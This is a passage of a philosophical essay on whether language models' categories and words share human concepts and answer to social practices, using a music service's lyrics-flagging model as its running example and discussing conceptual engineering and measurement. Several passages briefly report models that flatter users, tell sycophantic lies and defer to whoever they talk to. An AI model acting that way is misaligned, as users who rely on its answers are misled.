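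Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, wrote each of Gemma's descriptions by condensing Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. Some descriptions worked better than others. One new word made Gemma use "like" far more often than usual, with an effect slightly stronger than in the training examples. The description of that word reproduced only 32 percent of the effect, so Gemma had learned to follow a pattern that its answers mostly failed to describe.

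## Whether a model's categories answer to a social practice

When Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a new word, they chose the example replies, so they decided what counted as using the word correctly. Nobody made that decision for "misogynistic" in the music service's model. The model learned the word from the writing of millions of people. Raters and developers then changed how it responds to requests, and the service now removes songs based on its flags. If one of those flags is wrong, it must be wrong by somebody's standard.

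Haslanger has proposed that people's operative concept is the type that our best theory of the relevant social or linguistic practice relies on. For the school's word "parent", that type is the primary caregiver, since biological parenthood wouldn't explain why the school sends memos to grandmothers. To apply this proposal to a model, we first have to say which practice its sorting belongs to. A practice of classification is a shared activity of sorting things for some purpose, in which participants can correct one another. Any commercial model has several such practices around it.

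### The candidate practices

In a hypothetical song, a woman affectionately uses a slur for women about herself and her friends. A model flags the song as misogynistic, and we want to know whether that is a mistake.

The model learned the word from the people who wrote its training text, so they are the obvious group to consult, but they don't all use words alike. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, with an estimated 10 to 30 in the whole population. Each speaker assumed that other people shared their meaning. People may differ only in their conception of penguins, since they presumably all have the same birds in mind. With "misogynistic", the differences probably affect which cases people include, and the writers would disagree about our song.

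Raters have more recent influence on the model. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that developers train a chatbot to do well on a second model, which predicts what raters prefer on the whole. Raters' preference for a reply is a poor guide to whether it used words correctly, because non-expert raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints the user. The combined preference also may not match any one rater's. Stone and Stojnić invoke Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem from economics, which implies that no method of merging individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a few plausible conditions of fairness unless one person dictates the result.

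The developer's staff come closer to a practice in the full sense. They write rules, compare the model's behaviour with them, and change one or the other when they don't match, so they correct each other about how the model should sort things. But for anything their document doesn't spell out, they rely on what words like "demeaning" ordinarily mean. A specification is unlikely to mention affectionate slurs in songs, for example, so whether those count as demeaning depends on how English speakers use the word.

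People also act on the labels. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) gives creditworthiness, recidivism, cancer and combatants as examples of features that we presuppose AI systems can track when we let them influence decisions. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that only the people who receive a model's output can enforce its correctness. On this view, a children's radio station and an archive of sexism in pop music might treat the same flag differently and both be right.

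Cancer doesn't fit that view well. A hospital can't give a healthy patient cancer by acting on a wrong label, and pathologists can show that it made a mistake. Creditworthiness fits better, because lenders decide how much risk of default is too much. So some institutions that act on labels answer to outside experts, while others partly set the standard themselves.

A fifth possibility is that models have practices of their own. Fenoglio discusses experiments in which models developed conventions by interacting with each other. He thinks these conventions are stable patterns that become norms only if people at some point treat them as norms.

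On Haslanger's proposal, the best theory depends on what we want to explain, so the proposal doesn't settle which candidate is right. If we want to explain why certain songs never reach the service's family playlists, the relevant practice is the service's own filtering, which includes the model, and the type that explains the exclusions is "explicit". The 44 flags that the model put on songs that were explicit but not misogynistic are then typical cases. If we want to explain what a songwriter learns when she reads "misogynistic" beside her song, the relevant practice is that of English speakers, and the same 44 flags are false accusations.

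### Water, arthritis and deference

People still disagree about whether a model's words belong to English. Those who think they do draw on two thought experiments from the 1970s, neither of which involves computers.

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants speak a language that sounds like English and call the liquid "water". Before anybody knew any chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about their liquid, but people on Earth were talking about H₂O and people on Twin Earth about XYZ. The word doesn't seem to have changed its meaning when chemists worked out the formula, because they took themselves to have discovered what water was. So the difference in meaning has to come from the liquid that each community had been using the word for all along.

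Putnam also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. If he points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he has said something false. So his word "beech" must refer to beeches, even though nothing in his head distinguishes them from elms. He relies on people who know about trees to tell the two apart, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labour.

Burge's patient wrongly believes she has arthritis in her thigh. In the second step of his thought experiment, she has the same body, aches and history, but lives in a community whose doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. When she says there that she has arthritis in her thigh, she may well be right. Only other people's use of the word has changed, so what she believes must depend partly on that use.

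The patient counts as sharing her doctor's concept because she defers to him. Philosophers haven't agreed on exactly what deference is, but the clearest test is whether someone would change her use of a word to match the experts'. When the doctor explains that arthritis can't occur in the thigh, she stops saying that it can, rather than replying that it can in her sense of the word.

### The argument for shared concepts

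Applied to language models, these cases suggest an argument with three premises:

1. What a word refers to depends partly on how a community uses it and on the things that this use goes back to.
2. Someone who takes part in that use can have the concept while understanding it partially or even wrongly.
3. A language model takes part in that use.

If all three are true, the lyrics model's word "misogynistic" is about misogyny, even if its flags track something else. The model would be talking about one thing and reacting to another, as Haslanger was when she complained about her daughter's music.

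*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) supports the second premise with the example of Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence states that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but Kurt Gödel did that. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace out the same sentence, they would say nothing about anyone, because unlike Luke they don't belong to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.

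This changes a familiar objection to language models, that they receive only strings of symbols and nobody could get from the shapes of symbols to the things they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that Luke also received only a string, but the string's history determined what it referred to, even though Luke didn't know that history. A model trained on the same sentence receives a string with the same history. They conclude that the question is whether a model belongs to our linguistic community, and they say they can't settle it.

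They do think it looks more like Luke than like the ants, since it uses words in ordinary ways and people talk with it. A member may need to draw some of the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but connections between words are what a model is best at. They concede that its varied training data may place it in many speech communities at once, so that some of its words refer to nothing definite. The same is true of people, they say, though less so. (Whether the models then change those communities' use, which is the concern of *Technohybridism* (2026), is a separate matter.)

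Mandelkern and Linzen end with an imagined man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most of us would say that he had joined our community. He is a better case than the ants, but sympathy for his wish to get out and our knowledge that he is human may be influencing our judgment.

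Cappelen and Dever go further in the same direction. They think philosophers built theories of reference around human beings and should remove whatever is peculiar to us, including the requirement that a speaker have any particular attitude. They propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. If most of what a model absorbed under the name "Peano" came ultimately from Peano, the name refers to him, no matter how much of the information is false.

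### What GPT-3 was for

Mandelkern and Linzen mention the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2021 that chatbots could share our concepts but language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could not. Both kinds of system deal only in text, but Butlin distinguishes them because he thinks a system must represent things in the world before a community's usage can make its concepts the same as ours.

Butlin holds that what a system represents depends on its function. A descriptive representation has the job of carrying information about how things are, and the jobs of a system's parts follow from the job of the whole. The job of a program for sorting patients is to recommend the right treatment, and it can't do this well without keeping track of who has a rash. Some state inside it therefore has the job of carrying information about rashes, and that state is inaccurate if it occurs when the patient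 has no rash.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue texts in likely ways. Butlin says that this requires information about the word "skin" and the words that tend to appear near it, but none about skin itself. GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent on a set of trivia questions, which might suggest that it knew some facts. Butlin replies that it could correctly answer who ruled England before King John just by representing that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. A model that worked this way would probably also repeat popular misconceptions, since sentences stating them are common too.

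Another objection is that people used GPT-3 for tasks that concern the world. Butlin responds by distinguishing an artefact's proper function from any use that somebody later finds for it. Its proper function is the performance that guided its making, which explains why it is built as it is. A dictionary can hold a door open, but nobody designed it for that. Only proper functions determine what a system represents, because an account of its content is supposed to explain dispositions that some process selected.

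A chatbot that sorts patients passes this test. It would also need to recombine what it represents, so that if it can represent a red rash on a calf and a swelling on an ankle, it can represent a swelling on a calf too. Butlin expects a good one to manage this, because its users will have all sorts of symptoms in all sorts of places. Its concepts can then become ours in any of the ways that philosophers have proposed for people:

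- By deference. If the chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing a tattoo and a user corrects it, it should stop calling such drawings tattoos.
- By treating a word as automatically about the same thing as everyone else's word. Someone who first hears of "prairie style" architecture acquires a concept in this way, simply by taking up the phrase.
- By relying on reports. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call may learn that curlews are nearby only from a friend who can. A chatbot would learn about its users' headaches from what they told it.

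A chatbot has never had a headache, so it lacks experience rather than the medical knowledge that Burge's patient lacked. Butlin doubts that the missing experience matters much. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, surely understood the word "red", and if some concepts do require the experience, a person or chatbot without it could still have a closely related concept that is good enough for understanding the word.

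#### What post-training changes

Unlike the original GPT-3, the models people talk to today have been through post-training. Anyone who accepts Butlin's test will then want to know whether post-training gives them proper functions that concern the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that it can. When developers tune a model to be factually accurate, they select it for getting the world right, and its internal states can acquire the function of tracking how things are. Looking back on the paper, they note that such tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, and that models more often work inside systems that use tools.

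Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, takes the opposite view, that alignment training controls a model's outputs without significantly altering its internal representations. He points out that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities before developers introduced alignment training. Reblitz-Richardson's evidence on OLMo counts against part of this, since post-training rotated the model's moral subspace and created most of its refusal direction. Schüle may still be right about words such as "penguin", whose representations fine-tuning is unlikely to change much.

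On Butlin's test, however, even a small change to the network could give a state a new function if trainers made it for the right reason. A more serious worry is what the training selected for. If raters reward confident agreement, they select for replies that please them, and a state that tracks what the user wants to hear would serve as well as one that tracks the truth. The case is better when the score depends on a fact about the world, for instance when a developer trains a model on whether its programs run.

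The lyrics model is somewhere in between. The service wrote an instruction without changing the network, so sorting songs played no part in shaping the model. By the strict standard, flagging misogyny is a use of the model but not its proper function, just as a dictionary can hold a door open without that being its function. One could reply that post-training selected the model for carrying out instructions in general, including this one. If the service retrained the model on songs that its staff had labelled, flagging misogyny would plainly become a proper function, though the retrained model might be no better at it.

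### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree with the externalists about reference but deny that a model can take part in the social practice. They argue that using a word with its usual meaning requires certain intentions, which a model lacks.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with words that have two meanings. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and naturally assumes she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention settled which meaning "bat" had, even though her listeners had good reason to choose the other. When a model produces the same sentence without intending anything, there is no fact about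 which meaning it used.

Sita has two concepts for "bat", and her intention consists in one of them, rather than the other, having led her to speak. They think the same goes for words that aren't ambiguous. A row of letters has no meaning by itself and could belong to endless possible languages. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain, while in Canada it means footwear. Speakers have to pick one set of conventions, which they do without thinking.

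Deference needs an intention as well. Kripke, another founder of externalism, said that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor, although he learned the name from people who were. So acquiring a word from a community can't be enough for deference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that is all a model has done.

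Mandelkern and Linzen accept some of this, but reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, since Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word in line with its history in her community, the kind we'd attribute to a child who has never thought about reference. They leave open whether a model can have even that intention, and warn against asking more of models than of children.

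Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's categories can't answer to a social practice, partly for engineering reasons. They argue that software first splits text into short chunks of letters that needn't match words, which loses information about which units have meaning. Each chunk then gets one fixed code, so "bat" gets the same code whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The input does lack that information, but a network can use the context to identify which chunks belong together. The codes are fixed only at the network's first step, and after that a model can distinguish a word's senses. Schüle notes that language models represent "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play", and Stone and Stojnić explain how training separates the uses of "racket" for sports equipment from its uses for noise.

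Another argument doesn't depend on these details. Imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on their texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who think that a model's words get their meaning somewhat as a photocopy's do, because the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The argument works well against that claim but has much less force against Mandelkern and Linzen, since Putnam's Earthlings and their twins were also alike inside and still meant different things by "water".

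Cappelen and Dever's proposal has trouble with names that many people share. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model learned under "Muhammad", then a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that few effects represent their causes. Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever go much further in newer work, claiming that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with people, with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would consist in, given what we know about how it works.

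#### Slips and misdirected messages

Stone and Stojnić also defend the view that a chatbot's output is meaningful, but argue that even people's words can have meaning without matching intentions. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", and she has then used the word "bat" without intending to. A doctor who means to remind his child about a school test may accidentally send "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse. If the nurse tests the patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed the message, and it would be bizarre to tell her that it had no meaning. In their view, a string of letters is a particular word because of how the system selected it and how that selection connects, through earlier speakers, to the word's origin. A chatbot's output can meet this condition.

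Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that both speakers were trying to speak English. The doctor intended those words for somebody, and the other speaker made the slip while trying to say something. These cases show that a sentence can mean something other than what its speaker had in mind, but not that it can be meaningful without any intention behind it.

Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, their conclusion is about words, and they say they aren't asking whether the chatbot itself means anything. A railway sign that displays "delayed" can be true or false, though nobody thinks the sign has the concept of a delay. The flag on the affectionate song could likewise be false in plain English without the model participating in any social practice. That may be enough for a songwriter who wants the flag removed, but it isn't enough to support the third premise, which is about the model.

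### Being open to correction

A participant might need intentions, but philosophers in the tradition of Wittgenstein care more about whether others can hold it to a standard. In Wittgenstein's example, a man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain private sensation. Nobody else can check whether today's sensation is the same as last week's, and he has only his own impression to go by, so whatever seems right to him will be right. Wittgenstein concludes that "S" has no meaning. On this view, a person follows a rule only within a practice in which others can check, correct and ask for a justification, so producing results that fit the rule isn't enough. Fenoglio draws the same lesson from the "quus" example of Kripke's sceptic.

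The American philosopher Robert Brandom describes such a practice in more detail. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and other people keep a kind of score, noting what each speaker is committed to and whether she's entitled to it. A critic who calls a song misogynistic commits herself to the claim that it shows contempt for women. If someone challenges her, she has to point to the lyrics or take it back, and if she often does this badly, people will stop listening to her.

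Fenoglio argues that this scorekeeping happens only on the human side of a conversation with a model. The model produces candidate moves, and people decide whether they are correct and take responsibility for relying on them. He anticipates the objection that some models can predict their own behaviour or report on their internal states, and replies that these abilities are irrelevant because his criterion concerns the system's position. A participant is someone whom others can challenge and sanction, and who bears the consequences when they withdraw their trust. No behavioural test could show that a system meets this criterion, which he says is deliberate. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

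Many ordinary statuses can't be earned by performance alone, so the criterion isn't suspect just because no performance could satisfy it. Someone can know the law better than any judge without being one. But the comparison implies that such a status depends on what people decide to confer, which Fenoglio might not welcome. We give small children the status in question well before they can defend what they say. A child, though, has a stake in being believed, and it's hard to say what a model would lose if it weren't believed.

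#### Whether training teaches norms

Reto Gubelmann starts from a similar picture of language but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann 2024) contrasts theories on which words get their meaning by mapping onto things with theories on which they get it from social norms of correct and incorrect use. The worry that models have no contact with the things their words stand for arises only on the first kind of theory.

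Gubelmann's opponents rely on a thought experiment about an octopus. It taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, and then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. When the other writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks against it, the octopus supposedly can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Gubelmann replies that most people couldn't help in a bear attack either, and we don't conclude that they can't speak the language. The octopus could do well without any contact with sticks if it had also listened to two islanders who talk about nothing but fending off bears.

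*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) attributes to him the view that a community's norms leave traces in its texts, which a model can learn. That seems right as far as it goes, since people's writing is full of corrections and complaints about misuse, including long arguments about what counts as misogynistic.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, object that learning the traces of a norm isn't the same as being subject to it. They distinguish taking part in a normative practice from being something that people use within one. Training optimises a model's parameters, which changes what the model will do next time but doesn't give it a reason to do it.

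The objection is hard to resist when applied to training itself, although parents and teachers also drill children long before the children can follow reasons. It matters more that the children later respond to reasons. A chatbot does something at least superficially similar within a conversation. If a user tells the lyrics model that the singer is using the slur affectionately, about her friends, the model may withdraw the flag and explain why. The user's statement about the song then changes the model's answer without any change to its parameters.

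One difficulty with counting this as correction is that it usually lasts only as long as the conversation. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, insists that any claim about what a system can learn must specify the system, since a model together with its training procedure is different from the model alone. The lyrics model alone may lose the correction by the next song. The model together with a developer who collects complaints and retrains it can be corrected permanently, but then it's natural to say that the developer accepted the correction.

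The other difficulty is whom the model defers to. Burge's patient defers to her doctor, but wouldn't defer to a neighbour who told her that arthritis is a disease of the hair. Models tend to defer to whoever they are talking to, as in the sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues studied. Deferring to the user's preferences won't connect a model's words to expert use unless the user is an expert.

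A tester can investigate whether a model is open to correction. Wu describes two systems that sort devices by the same criterion, such as "has a trigger and a charge", and so agree on every device, including new ones. Both then receive labelled examples of a new category, and only one changes its criterion. Testing on the old category alone could not have revealed this difference. Similarly, the music service can't learn from the model's flags alone whether the model is open to correction. The service would have to correct it, sometimes with a good reason and sometimes with a silly one, such as that a song can't be misogynistic because it's in a major key, and then see how the model treats similar songs. If both kinds of reason work equally well, the model is yielding to pressure, but if only good ones work, it is behaving as a participant in the practice would.

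Wu would caution that failing the test wouldn't prove that the model lacks the concept, because people acquire good categories from teachers and experts that they couldn't work out or revise themselves. Fenoglio would say that passing it proves nothing about the model's standing. The result would still bear on the third premise as externalists understand it, since they take the clearest sign of deference to be a readiness to change one's use to follow the experts'.

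### Sorting without a practice

If the opponents are right and a model takes part in no social practice, "explicit" would still fit most of the lyrics model's verdicts, and the service could still use the word to predict which songs the model will flag. But when a verdict didn't fit, nothing would make that the model's error rather than a flaw in describing its category as "explicit".

We need a standard from outside the model to call its verdict a misapplication. If the flag is an English word, the standard probably comes from English, even on the most skeptical view of what models do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that we read a model's output by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, we take "bats" to mean the animals, because that makes the answer relevant. The songwriter can read her flag the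 same way, and it then means that she has contempt for women, which is false.

Patterns inside a network don't come with labels. The sentiment neuron makes errors only if its job is to detect sentiment, and OpenAI's researchers gave it that name. The early-layer direction in Llama that got negated sentences backwards was wrong only by comparison with truth, the standard Poulis and colleagues applied. Butlin's test would supply a standard for some of these patterns, if training selected them for a job, but not for others.

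Suppose the music service has another program, which divides the whole catalogue into groups by whatever regularities it finds. Group 17, which nobody has looked at, contains 900 fast songs and one slow ballad. We could describe it as fast songs with an exception, or look for a feature that all 901 share, but either way the ballad isn't in the wrong place. Then an employee listens to a few of the songs, names the group "Running" and offers it to joggers, who complain that the ballad doesn't belong there.

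## What makes a category the right one for a model

The joggers could complain about the ballad because group 17 had become a playlist called "Running", and songs in a running playlist should help people run. Before the employee named the group, nobody wanted it for anything, so nobody could have said which songs ought to be in it. In the same way, the target concept for a model depends on what somebody needs the category for.

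### From a purpose to a category

*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp 2025) sets out a procedure for deciding what to measure when auditing an AI system, and the procedure works for most choices of category. The auditor starts with the concept's normative function, meaning the reason the concept is worth having, and picks the version of the concept that best serves this function in the setting. She then breaks that version down into things someone can check and decides how much each should count. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call the versions "conceptions", but "candidates" is clearer because, unlike the vet's and the dog owner's conceptions of dogs, these versions can cover different cases.

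What a concept should do, its normative function, may differ from what it actually does. In a society that punishes some groups more harshly than others, talk of "justice" may help to keep those groups down, but that would be a bad reason to prefer one definition of justice to another. Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering*, argue that normative functions should guide how we improve concepts. The difference matters for AI companies too, since a rule about "emotional topics" may in practice protect a company from complaints even though its developers would justify it by how it helps users.

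To choose a target concept, developers therefore need to ask what the category is for, which concepts are candidates, which of them serves that purpose, whether the model can apply it reliably, and whom the resulting classifications affect. Haslanger's example of "parent" shows how this works. In an invented case, Daniel is a pupil whose adoptive mother, Helen, works abroad while her own mother, Ruth, looks after him.

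| Person | Looks after Daniel | Can legally consent for him | Biological progenitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | No | No |
| Helen | No | Yes | No |
| His birth parents | No | No | Yes |

If the school closes early, the assistant that handles its messages should tell Ruth. If Daniel needs permission for a trip abroad, the assistant should write to Helen. A clinic's assistant that assesses Daniel's risk of inherited heart disease needs to know about his birth parents. A model that had just learned the word "parent" from ordinary English would probably pick Helen in all three cases, which would be right only for the trip.

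Everyday messages need to reach an adult who will act on them that day, so "primary caregiver" is a better category for them than "legal guardian" or "biological progenitor". But the assistant can't see who looks after Daniel day to day. It could guess from past emails or use the first contact on the enrolment form. Suppose that for 1,000 pupils the guesses reach the caregiver 970 times and the form does so 940 times, but that four of the wrong guesses go to a relative whom a court has ordered to stay away from the child. The school should use the form and ask families to update old details, because a message to an old phone number is a nuisance, whereas telling a violent father when his son will be at the gate could be a disaster.

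At the clinic, the right category is easy to choose, but the facts may be missing. If Helen knows nothing about Daniel's birth parents, the assistant has to record their history as unknown and not substitute Helen's, even though the word "mother" naturally refers to her.

#### When to split a concept

Splitting "parent" into two or three concepts raises the question of where to stop, since anyone can split a concept. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine dividing justice into a-justice, for decision procedures whose names begin with the letters A to M, and b-justice, for the rest. This split is useless because it follows no regularity in the world. Distributive and procedural justice are a better pair, since one concerns who gets what and the other concerns how people decide.

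One suggestion is that a split is worth making when the parts have distinct functions and describing them separately is no more complicated than describing them together. Creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys are the same creatures, but hearts and kidneys do different jobs, so a biologist has a use for both concepts. Separating "caregiver" from "progenitor" passes this test easily. Caregivers tend to know whether a child slept badly, and progenitors share the child's genes, but little follows from the fact that somebody is one or the other. The test resembles Lewis's complaint that quadding is "worse by a disjunction".

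### Should models share human concepts?

A different approach starts from the concepts people already have. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that researchers can't give AI systems human values until the systems share human concepts. They borrow an example from the psychologist Jean Piaget. Young children who watch someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one believe there is now more juice. An adult and a child might both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about what a fair share is.

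Rane and colleagues' cases from AI are more alarming. One image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. A self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road away from any crosswalk, which they attribute to the system having no concept of someone crossing there. In both cases the system used a familiar label for an unfamiliar category, and people who work with such a system will misjudge what it's going to do.

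Rane and colleagues propose that developers hold models to at least the understanding of a concept that adults can expect of one another. For "apple", psychologists would find out what that understanding includes, such as how apples look and taste and which kinds come to mind first. Models would also need to adjust in conversation, as a person does on learning that the apple in question is green. They note that training on human ratings changes a model's behaviour, but that nobody knows whether it gives the model more human concepts.

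The proposal consists of an argument and a research plan, with no experiment. The studies of everyday objects described earlier came later, and they found model representations that closely resemble people's. The proposal is most convincing for such objects, because people mostly agree about them and a developer who asks for apples wants the things people ordinarily call apples.

It is less clear that shared concepts must come before shared values. In the juice example, the child and the adult both value fairness but lack a shared concept of volume. This shows that agreement requires both shared values and shared concepts, but not that one must come first. With "harmful" or "misogynistic", the concept can't be settled before the values, because deciding which cases it covers is itself a value judgment.

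#### When the human concept is the problem

Philosophers in Haslanger's tradition would add that some human concepts need repair. In 1950, the usual legal concept of rape did not cover a husband raping his wife. Developers whose model matched that concept perfectly would have achieved concept alignment, but the model would have been terrible.

In her best-known revision, Haslanger defines a woman, roughly, as someone whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that people associate with a female role in reproduction. Grote and Huang, in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, present this as the standard case of conceptual engineering. Haslanger began with a political goal, resisting oppression, and chose a definition that brings out women's social position, which a purely biological one obscures. Her proposal set off a long debate. The philosopher Katharine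 Jenkins, for example, objected that it leaves out some trans women.

Haslanger's definition would also be odd for a general-purpose chatbot, which would have to say that a sufficiently powerful queen isn't a woman. A clinic that sends reminders about cervical screening needs a category based on anatomy. An auditor looking for pay discrimination needs to know whom employers treat as women, which is much closer to Haslanger's concept. She chose her definition to help a theory of injustice, and models that do other work need other definitions.

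Ordinary usage is a sensible starting point for a model, especially when its users haven't said what they want, and a developer should have a reason for departing from it. Haslanger's work shows that such reasons can exist, but not that an AI company would be good at recognising them.

### Measuring a concept without reducing it to the measure

Whatever a concept is for, someone has to turn it into examples or numbers before a model can learn it or a tester can check it. A predictive model's target variable is the quantity it learns to estimate. *Good classification matters* (Köhler, 2025) argues that data scientists are doing conceptual engineering when they choose these variables, whether or not they think of it that way. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025), which draws on interviews with data scientists, likens constructing target variables to making something from whatever materials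 are at hand.

A poorly chosen category can do harm. One health algorithm, in use by 2013, was meant to find the patients who needed the most care, and it used the cost of their care as a stand-in for need. But cost also depends on things like insurance, which are unrelated to how ill someone is. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite a 2019 study which found that the algorithm gave black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, so black patients were offered less help.

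#### Predicting "poverty"

Mussgnug's *AI Operationalism* examines why researchers keep confusing concepts with their measures. Operationalising a concept means choosing a way to measure it, which all measurement requires. Operationalism goes further and treats the concept as nothing more than the measure.

Mussgnug's main example is a 2015 paper in *Science* in which Joshua Blumenstock and his co-authors predicted "poverty and wealth" in Rwanda from mobile phone records. They phoned about 900 subscribers and asked about their possessions. They combined the answers into an index, which approximated the wealth index from a large international household survey, and trained a model to estimate their index from people's phone use. Averaged by district, the estimates had a correlation of 0.916 with the survey.

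That is an impressive figure for predicting an index of possessions. The paper mostly calls this predicting poverty, and says little about what the index contains or whether it suits Rwanda. No single definition of poverty holds everywhere. Being poor in Berlin differs from being poor in sub-Saharan Africa, and a government planning for the next twenty years cares about different aspects of poverty than one handing out emergency relief. An index of possessions could easily miss a family who lost their income last month but still own a radio and a bicycle.

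Other critics blame this habit on poor training in measurement. Mussgnug thinks it also helps researchers who want governments to use their predictions. Governments want to reduce poverty, so the word "poverty" makes a prediction look relevant to policy without any argument that it is. Some papers in the field explain their measures carefully, and a few state that "poverty" will refer to one particular index. Mussgnug accepts that tying a word to one measure for a limited purpose can be valuable if researchers do it responsibly.

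Developers of language models face the same temptation. If a model refuses 98 percent of the requests on a list of harmful ones, that figure measures only how the model responds to that list. A company that reports it as the model's "harm score" is presenting a narrow measurement as a measure of harm in general, as the *Science* paper did with poverty.

#### The need for something to check

Grote and Huang argue that a revised concept will have little influence on machine learning unless researchers find a way to measure it, because otherwise nobody can train for it or test it. The computer scientist François Chollet redefined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and the definition spread widely because he published a test along with it. That test was the original set of the coloured-grid puzzles on which GPT-5.4 contradicted its own rules.

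This requirement can conflict with what people want a concept to do. A loan approval system ought to treat black Christian women fairly, not just black people, Christians and women taken separately. But each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Two genders, five races and six religions make 60 groups, so 3,000 applicants give an average of 50 in each. Adding four age bands makes 240 groups with an average of 12.5. If the true approval rate is 50 percent, the standard error of a group's measured rate rises from about 7 percentage points to about 14, and real discrimination becomes hard to tell from chance.

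Some statisticians deal with this by relaxing the standard as the groups get smaller. Grote and Huang point out that this gives the weakest protection to people who are often worst off already. An alternative guarantees every group a minimum standard of treatment but allows large differences above it. Neither method quite measures what people who care about such discrimination want to measure.

Sometimes a precise measure improves a concept. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of how well a database protects the people in it. Let A be a procedure that publishes statistics, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. The procedure satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results:

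P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the published results would have been almost as likely without your record, so they reveal almost nothing about you. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including your record can't raise the probability of any result by more than about 10.5 percent. Grote and Huang credit this precision with helping the concept spread to companies and governments, which can now negotiate over two numbers. The concept also drew regulators' attention to what outsiders can infer from statistics that an organisation deliberately publishes. But a hospital's published statistics could satisfy the definition while a receptionist read patients' files aloud. People can use the measure quite safely as long as they remember that it doesn't cover all of privacy.

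Grote and Huang write mainly about foundational concepts in machine learning, such as fairness and interpretability. The demand is easier to meet for the categories a language model applies, because the model can follow a description of "contempt for women" in ordinary prose, without a formula. The music service does need a set of songs on which careful people mostly agree, since otherwise it can't tell whether the model is applying the description. If its labellers agree on only 60 percent of the disputed songs, the fault may lie with the category, in which case more training won't help.

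### Changing the subject

If the service finds a category that is useful and easy to check, and keeps the old word for it, critics of conceptual engineering would say that it has changed the subject. P. F. Strawson made this complaint against Carnap, who wanted scientists to replace the everyday concept of fish, which had included whales, with a more exact one he called piscis. Someone who wants to know about fish in the everyday sense then gets an answer about something else. Haslanger faces the same complaint when someone asks what a woman is and receives a definition built for a theory of oppression.

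Epistemic amelioration, in Haslanger's sense, avoids the objection that revising a concept changes the subject, because it leaves the concept's boundary where it was. When the boundary does move, many philosophers hold that the subject stays the same as long as the new concept serves the old one's function. This works well for "planet", which still sorts the bodies that astronomers study. It helps less when the reformer thinks the old function was a bad one, as with a concept of justice that serves to keep some people subordinate. It can also be too permissive, because "caregiver" and "emergency contact" may serve the same function for a school office without being the same concept.

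Grote and Huang argue that a revised concept should still refer to roughly the same things, because otherwise the people meant to adopt it won't. By that standard, Haslanger's "woman" is a riskier proposal than Carnap's piscis. But the standard is only a guide to which revisions people will adopt, and an unpopular revision might still have been right.

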